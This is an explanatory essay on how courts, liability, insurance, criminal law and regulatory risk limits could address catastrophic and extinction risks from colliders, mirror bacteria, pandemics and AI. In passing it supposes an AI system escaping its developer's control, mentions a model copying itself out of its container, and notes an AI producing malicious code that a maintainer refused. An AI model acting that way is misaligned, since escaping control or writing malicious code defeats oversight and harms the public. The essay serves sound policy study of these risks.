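The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts overturn agency actions that are "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion". This could in principle cover an agency's experiment, but Congress wrote the act for agencies that make rules and decide cases, before the government ran enormous laboratories. The act also excludes decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, and judges disagree about how far that exclusion goes. Johnson concluded that a bold judge could hear such a case, though a cautious one could easily refuse.

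Environmental law only requires an agency to study the consequences of what it plans to do. In 1997 opponents of NASA's Cassini probe, which carried plutonium, sued to stop the launch. The judge found that NASA had considered the possible accidents. The court could not decide whether the launch was too dangerous, because the judge said it could not "second guess the expertise of the federal agency".

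### Johnson's proposal and its critics

Johnson wants courts to review such decisions without deferring to the agency. Congress could amend either of the 1946 statutes to allow this for catastrophic and irreversible risks, or judges could reinterpret the doctrines they created. A judge has no career or budget at stake in the experiment, unlike the agency that runs it. Opposing lawyers would also search for weaknesses that insiders overlook.

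In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an earlier article about the LHC, Johnson suggested that a judge could examine how the safety assessment was made without having to decide who was right about the physics. Johnson set out four groups of questions: whether the underlying theory is likely to change, whether the work contains errors, whether the scientists were careless or too trusting, and whether they were biased. Johnson later added the possibility of fraud.

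A judge applying these criteria might well have paused RHIC in 1999, because the panel had an interest in the result, wrote its report quickly, and soon had to withdraw its reassuring description of the risk. Yet RHIC was very probably safe. Johnson's method detects unreliable assessments, which are much more common than dangerous experiments, so a short delay for an independent review would usually be more sensible than a ban.

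Critics doubt that judges are the right people for this. When Johnson first outlined the idea online, one commenter objected that nobody would accept a ruling from a judge who admitted not understanding the science. The CERN physicist John Ellis said that a court's job is "to get at the truth", and did not see how it could avoid the scientific question. Another commenter pointed out that a judge would risk ridicule by stopping a multi-billion-dollar project over an obscure theory, but would risk nothing by letting it continue. That would give judges a career interest too, which weakens one of Johnson's main reasons for trusting them.

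Arvidsson objects that Johnson barely considers having one agency regulate another. Johnson devotes little more than two pages of a 60-page article to why courts would do the job well, and most of the rest to why agencies should not judge themselves. An outside regulator would be as independent of the laboratory as a court, could employ physicists, and would not have to wait for someone to sue. Johnson would probably reply that Congress is unlikely to create such a regulator before a disaster. That makes court review a reasonable second choice, at least for government laboratories.

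### Why damages fail for extinction

Sovereign immunity does not protect a private company, so its victims can sue for damages. For very dangerous activities, the common law often imposes strict liability, so the company must pay even if it was careful. The English judges who established this principle in *Rylands v. Fletcher* said that a landowner who keeps something dangerous on his land "does so at his peril". Johnson observes that a catastrophic and irreversible risk puts everyone in peril, not just whoever creates it.

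The threat of damages gives a company no financial reason to avoid causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. If a court valued each life at $1 million, which is low by the standards of rich countries, the deaths of all 8.2 billion people would come to $8.2 quadrillion, many times what the world produces in a year. Even a one-in-a-million chance of causing them would be an expected loss of $8.2 billion. A company that had to bear that loss would think hard before going ahead.

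Damages might still help if courts awarded them for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. But people can normally claim compensation only if they were harmed, and a near miss may not harm anyone. For example, the software maintainer who refused Claude Mythos 5's malicious code would have had little to claim for.

### Punitive damages and insurance

According to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that is correlated with an uninsurable risk. Courts and juries would estimate how strong the correlation was. For example, if an AI system caused a modest loss by escaping its developer's control, the developer would pay for that loss and also for the much larger disaster it risked.

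The damages needed can soon exceed what a company can pay. Suppose a company's work has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing extinction and a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a smaller accident of the same kind. To make the company bear the full expected loss of $8.2 billion a year, a court would have to award $820 billion after the smaller accident. A company with $10 billion could pay no more than that, so its expected cost would be $100 million a year, about 1% of the right amount. This is much better than nothing, but it would not make the company behave as if it bore the whole risk.

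American constitutional law might not allow even that much. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* warns that Weil's scheme may violate the right to due process and would require a major change across all of tort law. Smaller accidents that reliably signal a larger danger may also be hard to find, and companies may not know from an occasional huge award which precautions to take.

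Novelty alone is a weak objection to Weil's approach. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts how American lawyers and judges deliberately made tort law a tool of economic policy in the mid-twentieth century. Lawyers and judges could change it again. It is harder to see how the approach could deal with a danger that gives no warning, such as a mirror bacterium that spreads after the first leak.

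Compulsory insurance would increase the money available for damages. If the company in the example had to carry $100 billion of insurance that covered punitive awards, the expected payout would rise to $1 billion a year. The insurer would then have a reason to inspect the company and charge more for dangerous work. But insurers set premiums by the claims they expect to pay, and they would pay none after an extinction, so the insurer would have no more financial reason than the company to worry about one.

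*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* argues for making the government the insurer of last resort, with fees that depend on each developer's risk. Developers would pay before anything goes wrong, which solves the problem that nobody may be left to sue afterward. But the fee would be hard to set. The RHIC panel's revised bounds on the collider's risk ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on its assumptions. If each life is valued at $1 million, a fee covering today's population would be $82 billion at the first figure and $164,000 at the second. Estimates for AI also vary widely, and developers would have an incentive to argue for the low end.

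### Stopping an activity before it does harm

An injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it, avoids these problems because a court can issue it before the harm occurs. Johnson cites a 1946 American case in which a mining company planned to remove the coal columns that held up the roof of its mine. The owner of a railway above the mine feared that the ground would sink and derail a train. The appeal judges thought the odds might well be against such a disaster, but they still ordered an injunction.

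That case was easier to judge than one about extinction, for two reasons. People had seen ground sink and trains derail before, so the judges did not have to choose between untested theories. They could also compare a limited loss with the value of the coal. Arvidsson describes how Johnson tried the same comparison for the LHC. If the loss is infinite, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs any benefit, so a judge would have to forbid every experiment that was not perfectly safe. If the chance is exactly zero, there is nothing to weigh. To get a usable answer, a judge has to put a finite value on the loss, for instance by counting only people now alive.

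The physicist Francesco Calogero, another critic of the RHIC reviews, suggested a limit instead. He would probably have approved a worthwhile experiment given a reliable guarantee that the yearly chance of ultimate catastrophe was below one in a trillion. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is fewer than 0.01 expected deaths a year. A judge could apply such a limit, but it would be odd for a single judge to choose it for the whole world while deciding a case.

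Private citizens would also have to overcome the rule against suits based on speculative fears. A state government may find it easier to sue because it can act on behalf of the public, as California is doing against OpenAI. Even then, stopping one developer may not reduce the risk much if a competitor abroad continues.

### Endangerment as a crime

Criminal law can punish people for creating a danger even if nobody gets hurt. Many American states have a crime of reckless endangerment, which typically means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk of killing or seriously injuring someone. Firing a gun towards a crowd is a standard example. When a company could never pay for the harm it might cause, the threat of damages may not deter its executives, but they may still fear prison.

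Prosecutors mostly use these laws against conduct that resembles something that has killed people before. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after a gunman used ChatGPT to help plan a shooting that killed two people. AI has not yet killed anyone in the way that people who fear extinction have in mind, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that an unprecedented danger was real.

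In *Endangering humanity: an international crime?* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed a crime called postericide, which she defines as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near-extinction of humanity. Prosecutors could bring charges before a disaster happened. McKinnon argues that the moral reasons for having international criminal law, which already covers genocide and crimes against humanity, also support adding postericide.

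Intentional postericide would be fairly simple to judge. Someone who built a virus to kill everyone would have no defence, though most countries could already convict that person under existing law. The new crime would matter more for people who do not want a disaster but accept some chance of one. Prosecutors would have to prove that these people were reckless.

Some colleagues of the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In an interview published in 1959, Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent found nothing in the scientists' analysis that could have produced this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made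 the number up and that it was far too high.

If the interview was accurate, Compton knowingly accepted a three-in-a-million risk to everyone, equivalent to about 7,000 expected deaths at the time. A jury would still have struggled to convict him, because three in a million does not sound like a "substantial" risk in the ordinary sense. He would have said that the war justified it, and Bethe would have testified that there was no real risk at all.

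An AI company's executives could offer similar defences. They could call respected experts who think the risk is negligible, and argue that less careful competitors would build the same systems if they stopped. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That would help to prove that they were aware of the risk, but not that taking it was unjustifiable. An executive who sincerely believed that AI could not cause extinction would not be reckless, however poor the reasons for that belief.

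If a crime requires proof that the defendant knew of the risk, it could discourage companies from studying the danger. A developer that recorded its own estimate of a 1% risk would be creating evidence for a future prosecutor, while one that never made an estimate would be safer from conviction. Legislators could avoid this by making it an offence to skip a required safety assessment, to lie in one, or to go ahead without permission. A prosecutor could prove any of these without settling the scientific dispute about the danger, but only if legislators had first specified who must carry out the assessment and what result would be good enough.

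## Why agencies leave extreme risks out of their rules, and how reviews could include them

American agencies must already compare a significant rule's expected benefits and costs in money terms before they issue it. This is called benefit-cost analysis, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews the result. An agency could include a small chance of human extinction in the analysis, but this risk rarely reaches that stage because the agency must first decide to write a rule.

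### How a rule reaches the agenda

Congress explicitly required about a third of federal regulations, according to Phillips-Robins, and most of the others are routine updates to older rules. An executive order requires agencies to hold yearly meetings on their priorities and send their plans to OIRA, but this seems to have little effect on what they choose to do.

*Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore, 2022) explains that lawsuits, congressional hearings, petitions, lobbying, accidents in the news and changes of president also influence the agenda. Benefit-cost analysis has no formal role in setting it, so nobody has to compare the dangers an agency is working on with those it has never considered. Courts usually won't overturn a rule because the agency could have done more good with a different one.

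Suppose an official at a health agency wants to ban companies from building mirror bacteria. No statute tells the agency to write such a rule, so the proposal competes with work that Congress or a court has ordered. The official's superiors may also doubt that they have the authority to issue the rule. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" for certain regulatory powers, and Livermore thinks the test is so vague that agencies cannot be sure which rules will pass.

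If the official goes ahead, the agency must collect data, give reasons, invite public comments, satisfy OIRA and probably defend the rule in court, none of which is required if the official gives up. American law lets courts compel an agency to act when it has unlawfully withheld action, but the standard for plaintiffs is so high that Livermore calls the provision "nearly a dead letter". OIRA normally reviews only the rules that agencies propose, so it does not review the decision to do nothing about mirror bacteria.

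Agencies clearly regulate extreme risks too little, since OIRA has almost no proposals on them to cut back. This arrangement would work well if agencies always tried to regulate too much, because they would propose rules against every danger within their authority and OIRA would remove the wasteful ones. The economist William Niskanen gave a reason to expect such overregulation: agency heads want larger budgets and more power. Livermore replies that a larger budget does not raise an agency head's pay in any straightforward way, and that some political appointees want to shrink the agencies they run. He thinks agencies do too much in some fields and too little in others.

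### Why rare disasters get little attention

Livermore gives legal, political and psychological reasons for this neglect. The legal reason is that often either no agency is responsible for an extreme risk or too many are. Before Covid-19, several federal agencies, the states and local governments shared responsibility for pandemics. No single agency had the job of preparing for one, even though earlier outbreaks had shown that coronaviruses were a threat.

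Most of the people a global disaster would kill cannot vote in American elections, because they live abroad or have not been born. A politician who spends money on prevention today may also leave office long before anyone benefits. Livermore cites the distribution of Covid-19 vaccines as evidence that national governments neglect foreigners, since rich countries had more than they needed while poorer ones went short. The Obama and Biden administrations counted climate damage abroad when they estimated the cost of carbon emissions, while the first Trump administration preferred to count only damage at home.

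The psychological evidence is more mixed. People sometimes ignore a danger once its probability falls below a certain level, and they may avoid thinking about a frightening disaster they feel powerless to prevent. Some play down a problem because they dislike the solution, such as closer government supervision of technology. But people also overestimate dangers that are vivid or that they dread, and films have made several kinds of apocalypse vivid. Livermore admits the overall effect is ambiguous. Psychology may therefore explain erratic attention better than constant neglect.

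The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the neglect of rare, extreme risks the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the better-known tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, through everyday behaviour that anyone can observe. Wiener gives three reasons why rare, extreme risks are neglected: people have no experience of them, public concern does not keep pace with the number of victims, and punishment and damages deter nobody if no court would survive to impose them. The first reason fits the history of safety law well, since new rules on lifeboats and dams came after disasters.

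### Small probabilities and fat tails

An agency analyzing an extreme risk has to decide how to treat a tiny, uncertain probability. Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has allowed agencies to round such a risk down to zero in some circumstances. Some agencies also ignore risks below a fixed probability. Rounding a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction down to zero leaves out 330 expected deaths in the United States alone. At $7 million per death, a low official value, preventing them would be worth about $2.3 billion.

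Analysts can also underestimate a risk by choosing the wrong distribution. Human height has thin tails. The average American man is 5 ft 9, and nobody has ever reached 9 ft. Stock prices, pandemics, wars and earthquakes have fat tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 share index between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, but if monthly changes had followed the same kind of curve as height, the largest would have been about 16%.

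Climate change may also have a fat tail. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that implies a 5% chance of more than five degrees of warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. That estimate fits both a thin-tailed distribution, with little chance of exceeding about six degrees, and a fat-tailed one, with a more than 1% chance of exceeding ten degrees.

If a probability distribution has a fat enough tail, meaning that larger losses become less likely slowly enough, the expected loss has no limit. Suppose a loss of $1 billion has a 1 in 100 chance, and each loss ten times as large is one-fifth as likely. The $1 billion loss adds $10 million to the expected total, the $10 billion loss adds $20 million and the $100 billion loss adds $40 million. The additions keep doubling, so the total grows without limit. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that standard assumptions about society's dislike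 of risk can produce the same result for climate change. That result would imply spending almost all of a country's income on prevention.

An analyst, like a judge weighing an injunction, can avoid an infinite answer by giving extinction a finite value. In the invented example, however, the largest loss the analyst allows accounts for about half of the total, so the answer depends mainly on the maximum the analyst chooses. Richard Posner, the judge who wrote about the collider panel, proposed $600 trillion as a minimum cost of extinction. Valuing only the lives of 330 million Americans at $7 million each gives $2,310 trillion, almost four times as much.

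If an agency places a large enough value on preventing extinction, tiny probabilities of preventing it will also outweigh all other benefits. The agency might then cut a programme that would almost certainly save thousands of people from air pollution to pay for one with a minute chance of preventing extinction. Philosophers call this fanaticism. It is hard to avoid, because most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for saving vastly more lives. Someone who started with a 100% chance and made that trade a million times, multiplying the chance by 0.99999 each time, would end up with about a 1 in 22,000 chance of saving anyone.

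Phillips-Robins thinks officials can avoid most such conclusions by being more sceptical of larger claims. A claim that a rule will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions often rests on a mistake. Officials should still do the calculation, but they should also explain why the danger is real and why the rule would reduce it, without relying on the numbers. A ban on mirror bacteria could pass this test, since biologists can describe step by step how the bacteria might evade immune systems and spread.

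### What the benefits to living Americans would justify

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary benefit-cost analysis already supports much more spending on prevention, even if it gives no weight to future generations. Many people who want governments to prevent extinction appeal instead to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on this argument, because many voters reject it and it could justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive for very small reductions in risk.

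They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17% in a century, or 1.85% in a decade if the risk stays constant. If a catastrophe killed five billion out of nine billion people, each American would have a 5/9 chance of dying in it. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

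Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures, including vaccine research, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, preventing 181,500 deaths on average in a population of 330 million.

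To put a price on those deaths, they use the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's range for 2021 started at about that figure. The last step is discounting, which reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. Shulman and Thornley use a rate of 7% a year and assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets all the benefits after ten years:

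181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so their benefits alone exceed the cost.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit divided by $400 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 0.1 points; $7 million per life; 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| The same, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 1.3 |
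| As in the first row, but risk falls by only 0.05 points | $323 billion | 0.8 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points; $11.8 million per life; 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

Most of the inputs are cautious. The calculation uses a high discount rate and a low value of a life, and it leaves out foreigners and smaller disasters. The weak point is the size of the risk reduction. Shulman and Thornley support it mainly with a thought experiment in which they imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the available evidence, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This clarifies what they believe, but it is not evidence that the package would work.

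The package breaks even if it reduces the decade's risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. If the risk is 1.85%, the package has to remove only about a thirtieth of it. If the risk is a tenth as large, the package has to remove a third, which would be hard to achieve with vaccines and diplomacy. If the risk is a hundredth as large, even removing it completely would not be worth $400 billion. Leaving out the risk from AI but keeping Ord's other two figures gives a risk of about 0.8% in a decade, and the package would have to remove about a thirteenth of it.

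The itemised costs add up to about $320 billion, of which about $300 billion is for biological threats and only $10 billion for AI, even though AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk. Ord's 3% figure for engineered pandemics implies a risk of about 0.3% in a decade. The biological measures would have to remove about 15% of that risk to justify their cost. That share would be smaller if, as Shulman and Thornley think, an engineered pandemic could kill five billion people without ending humanity's prospects.

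Their case for the biological measures also has a less speculative version, which uses the cost of Covid-19 and requires no estimate of the chance of extinction. One estimate puts that cost at $16 trillion for the United States. Reducing the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would then be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion the biological measures cost.

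If these numbers are roughly right, purely selfish American voters should want more prevention, so the neglect cannot be entirely because most of the victims would be foreign or unborn. The same method could justify rules as well as spending. A rule that reduced the decade's risk by 1 in 100,000 would be worth about $6.5 billion to Americans, based on the figures in the first row of the table. The agency would still have to persuade a court that its estimate of the risk reduction had a sound basis.

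### Precaution and deep uncertainty

Some economists and philosophers think nobody should use a number in such cases. They distinguish risk, where people can assign probabilities, from deep uncertainty, where they can't. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific way to calculate the chance of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King apply the same reasoning to pandemics, nuclear war and hostile robots. The social theorist Jon Elster questioned whether anyone would act on a political scientist's estimate of the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000.

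Phillips-Robins answers with Milton Friedman's argument that people's decisions show how likely they must think an event is, whatever they say about its probability. A commuter who calls the chance of a terrorist attack unknowable but still takes the subway is behaving as if the chance were very small. Officials also have to act as if a risk were large or small, even when they choose to do nothing about it.

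This argument proves less than Phillips-Robins thinks. A government that turns down the $400 billion package is acting as if the package would reduce the decade's risk by less than 1 in 1,600, but it would make the same decision whether it believed the reduction was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 billion. Friedman's argument does show that officials can often decide without a precise probability, because they only have to judge whether the true value is above or below the break-even point. Sometimes they can do that with confidence.

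The main alternative is the precautionary principle. Most versions of it recommend strong action against extreme threats even when nobody knows how likely they are. Under a strict version, called maxmin, officials must choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Phillips-Robins objects that maxmin would forbid a new heart drug expected to save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001% chance that the trials had missed a serious long-term danger.

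The precautionary principle also gives no clear answer when either allowing or banning an activity could lead to catastrophe. Research on new pathogens, for example, might prevent the next pandemic or cause it. Even when everyone agrees on the danger, the principle does not settle how much to spend or which measures to buy, and no policy can eliminate the possibility of a pandemic. Some supporters would apply the principle only to dangers above a minimum level of plausibility, but officials would then be using probabilities again.

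These are good objections to precaution as a general method, but they are weaker against a ban on building mirror bacteria. Scientists could still study useful mirror molecules, so a ban would give up few benefits, and it would create no obvious catastrophe of its own. Precaution and benefit-cost analysis would probably both support this ban. They are more likely to lead to different conclusions about advanced AI, where a ban could also delay cures for serious diseases.

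### Two plans for making agencies look

Livermore thinks better calculations would achieve little by themselves, because agencies do them only after deciding to write a rule. He proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review, which a president could start by executive order. OIRA would convene a working group, and each agency would send it a plan for finding catastrophic risks within the agency's mandate. The group would invite public comments and recommend new rules or laws within 300 days. After dealing with the backlog, it would continue with regular updates.

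OIRA has prompted agencies to act before. Under George W. Bush, it sent about a dozen public "prompt letters" suggesting rules for them to consider. The letter Livermore considers perhaps the most successful urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels showing the trans fat in food. Under Barack Obama, agencies had to look for existing rules worth changing and identified several hundred reforms that promised billions of dollars in net savings. Livermore concedes that these exercises may have taken time from more valuable work. He also warns that OIRA is already short of staff and would need more money for the review.

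A review of risks within agencies' mandates could still miss the most important ones. No agency's mandate covers the training of AI models, so no agency would have to include the risks of training in its plan. Livermore's working group could address this by recommending legislation, but only if it looked beyond the plans that agencies submitted.

Phillips-Robins proposes three measures to accompany this review. The first is an executive order requiring each agency with relevant risks to send OIRA a yearly plan, with expert estimates of the risks' probability and size and proposals for reducing them. The second is a set of non-binding principles encouraging agencies to keep a register of extreme risks and not to ignore a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary level. The third is to add advice on catastrophic and existential risks to Circular A-4, the government's guidance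 on benefit-cost analysis.

The yearly plans are probably the most useful of the three, because an agency would have to put something in writing even if it did not intend to make a rule. Congress and journalists could then ask why it had done nothing. But the plans could become another formality, like the yearly priority meetings.

### What became of Circular A-4

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which includes OIRA, first issued Circular A-4 in 2003. In that version, OMB told agencies to use discount rates of 3% and 7%. The Institute for Policy Integrity criticised these rates as outdated and said they greatly reduced the value of effects on future generations. OMB also told agencies to focus on Americans and report effects abroad separately, so the main calculation would leave out about 96% of the deaths in a disaster that killed everyone.

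OMB published a draft revision of Circular A-4 in April 2023. LawAI (2023), a legal research institute, asked OMB to make clear that the "important" effects agencies must analyse include catastrophic and existential threats, even very unlikely ones, and to set a minimum period for agencies to look ahead. The final version, published in November, lowered the discount rate to 2% and explained when agencies could consider effects in the rest of the world, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*.

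The new rate greatly increased the present value of preventing distant disasters. At 7%, preventing $1 trillion of damage a century from now is worth about $1.2 billion today. At 3% it is worth $52 billion, and at 2%, $138 billion. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of OMB's eight peer reviewers, supports a rate below 7% but considers OMB's draft figure of 1.7% too low and too precise. Cordes suggests about 3%, with alternatives from 2% to 4% or 5%.

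The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, published by the White House, that told OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which is again the guidance for rules. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) brought back the 1992 version of the separate guidance on federal spending programmes.

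The return to the older guidance has a limited effect on the case for preventing extreme risks. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation uses the 7% rate and counts only Americans, so its result still holds under that guidance. Livermore was writing while the 2003 circular was in force, and he thought many steps against catastrophic risks would pass its tests. The older guidance does more to weaken the case for preventing disasters that are a century away or would mostly kill people abroad.

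The order that revoked the new circular also set limits on new rules that may be bigger obstacles. For each new rule or guidance document, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, as APTA's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* describes. For the 2025 fiscal year, the total cost of new rules, minus the savings from repeals, had to be well below zero. The cost of a ban on mirror bacteria would count toward that total however many lives the ban might save. Livermore criticised a similar two-for-one rule from the first Trump administration for ignoring net benefits.

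The White House's May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, tells agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only if the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent. The order fairly criticizes officials who treated a worst-case projection as likely, since a benefit-cost analysis should give an unlikely disaster only the weight that its probability justifies. The exception for pertinent scenarios allows such an analysis, and the order also requires officials to state how uncertain they are. But a nervous official could easily read the order as a reason to leave extinction out.

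Even good guidance may have little effect if agencies lack the means to follow it. *Guidance Is Not Enough* notes that most comments on the 2023 revision focused on its wording, while barriers to implementing good practice remain a major concern.

### The 2022 law and RAND's assessment

Congress already requires one broad review of extreme risks, a report from the Department of Homeland Security every ten years. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the report must include expert estimates of the risks and an assessment of whether they are likely to rise or fall significantly in the next ten years. According to the U.S. Code, it must also include proposals for better ways to assess the risks and, where appropriate, recommendations for legislation. The report resembles parts of Livermore's review, but the law does not require each agency to produce its own plan.

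The first report was due in December 2023, but RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) came out in late October 2024. It looks 30 years ahead and covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, and it estimates their likelihood where the researchers thought they could. They found that the overall risk had been rising in recent years and would probably rise further in the coming decade. They expected the risks from supervolcanoes and from asteroids and comets to stay the same, so the increase comes from dangers that people create or can make worse.

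The next report is not due until December 2033. That wait is acceptable for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI. If the department concluded in that report that a company was putting everyone at risk, the law would let it recommend new legislation but not stop the company.

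## Extending numerical limits to billions of deaths

A law that let a regulator stop such a company would have to specify how much risk is too much. Legislators could take the numerical limits that regulators already use for factories and power stations and extend them to an accident that kills everyone alive. The answer would depend enormously on which limit they started from.

### Three limits for the same disaster

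An F-N limit line caps the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people at C / N^α. Extending it to extinction means setting N to 8.2 billion. The line through Britain's anchor point (C = 0.01, α = 1) gives

0.01 / 8,200,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹² a year

or about 1.2 in a trillion. The Dutch line for hazardous installations (C = 0.001, α = 2) gives

0.001 / 8,200,000,000² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²³ a year

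A limit of 1 in a million on individual risk needs no extension, because it already limits the chance of killing everyone to 1 in a million.

| Starting point | Highest yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit of 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| Line through the UK anchor | 1.2 in a trillion | 0.01 |
| Dutch line | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹³ |

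No regulator has adopted any of these figures as a limit on the risk of extinction. The British calculation starts from a limit for an accident at one industrial site that kills 50 or more people, and extrapolates it to an accident 164 million times as deadly. The result is close to the one in a trillion that physicist Francesco Calogero suggested for collider experiments.

The loosest and strictest limits differ by a factor of almost 10¹⁷, which is the product of three smaller factors. The UK line is 820,000 times stricter than the individual limit. The Dutch line is stricter than the UK line by a factor of 10 because its base point is lower, and by a further factor of 8.2 billion because its slope is steeper.

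Each number depends on a judgment about how to add up deaths. An individual limit caps the risk imposed on any one person, however many others face the same risk. A line of slope 1, which TU Delft calls "risk neutral", counts every death equally. A line of slope 2, which it calls risk averse, counts a death for more when other people die in the same accident. At the far end of the Dutch line, each death counts 8.2 billion times as much as the death of someone who dies alone.

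These judgments hardly conflict for small accidents. If an accident would kill everyone exposed to it, the UK line permits the same frequency as the one-in-a-million individual limit when 10,000 people are exposed, and the Dutch line does when about 32 are. Regulators chose these rules for sites where the disagreement was modest, and the disagreement becomes absurdly large only when someone extends the rules to the whole world.

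None of the three rules treats extinction as a special kind of loss. The Dutch line allows events that kill everyone only a quarter as often as events that kill half of humanity, and the UK line allows them half as often. Many people would want a much larger gap, because the surviving half could rebuild and have descendants. A regulator could account for this by including future people in N. If it counted a hundred times as many people, the UK limit would become 100 times stricter and the Dutch limit 10,000 times stricter. But it would have to decide how many future people to count, and voters are unlikely to agree on that.

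### A real limit, for samples from Mars

Space agencies have already set a numerical limit for a threat to the whole biosphere. Rock and dust from Mars might contain organisms that would harm life on Earth. The European Space Agency (ESA) therefore requires that the probability of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle of 0.01 micrometres (a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre) or larger be no more than 1 in a million over the first 100 years after the samples leave Mars. Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, traces the figure to a 2012 study group at the European Science Foundation, which matched it to international standards for biosafety and risk management. The limit is therefore based partly on standards for ordinary hazards, and the group's report, ESF (2012), includes a section on the risk levels that regulators use in other fields.

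The one-in-a-million limit is still in force. An ESA safety panel asked in 2023 for an update of the 2012 study, and the reviewers concluded that the requirement was still adequate. They thought the planned samples less risky than material from deeper underground, where living organisms would have more protection from cosmic radiation, but did not think this justified relaxing any precautions. As Stoll reports, they called one in a million "a practical convention" and recommended research into whether the public still finds it acceptable after recent pandemics. They would want an immediate reassessment if scientists confirmed signs of life on Mars before the samples came back.

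ESA's limit applies to the release of a particle, which could cause extinction only if it carried a living organism that survived on Earth, spread and proved deadly. The chance that a released particle would kill everyone must be below about 1 in 8,200 to meet the extended UK limit over the full century, and below about 1.5 in a quadrillion to meet the Dutch limit. Most biologists would probably put the chance far below 1 in 8,200, but nobody can measure it.

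Limiting release makes the rule much easier to apply, because engineers can test seals, drop containers and calculate how often a weld fails, but they cannot test how an unknown organism would affect the biosphere. According to slides published by the National Academies, NASA's 2022 technical standard also lets mission planners make a case for containment based on the design of the mission and the likelihood that unsterilised material is present. A similar rule for AI might limit the chance that a model copies itself out of its developer's computers, although a model, unlike a rock, can try to escape its container.

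### How much risk the benefits might justify

The Mars limit does not account for what people gain from the samples. Supporters of AI often argue that its large benefits justify accepting more risk from it than from a factory. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) turns this argument into a numerical model. He supposes that AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate, but also carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society can use the AI for as many years as it likes and then stop, keeping what it has gained.

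The best time to stop depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with what people consume in a year. An American's year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is roughly 6. People should keep using the AI until the ratio reaches

growth rate / yearly extinction risk

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, they should stop when the ratio reaches 10. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio rises. How fast it rises depends on their attitude to risk, which economists summarise in a coefficient called γ (gamma).

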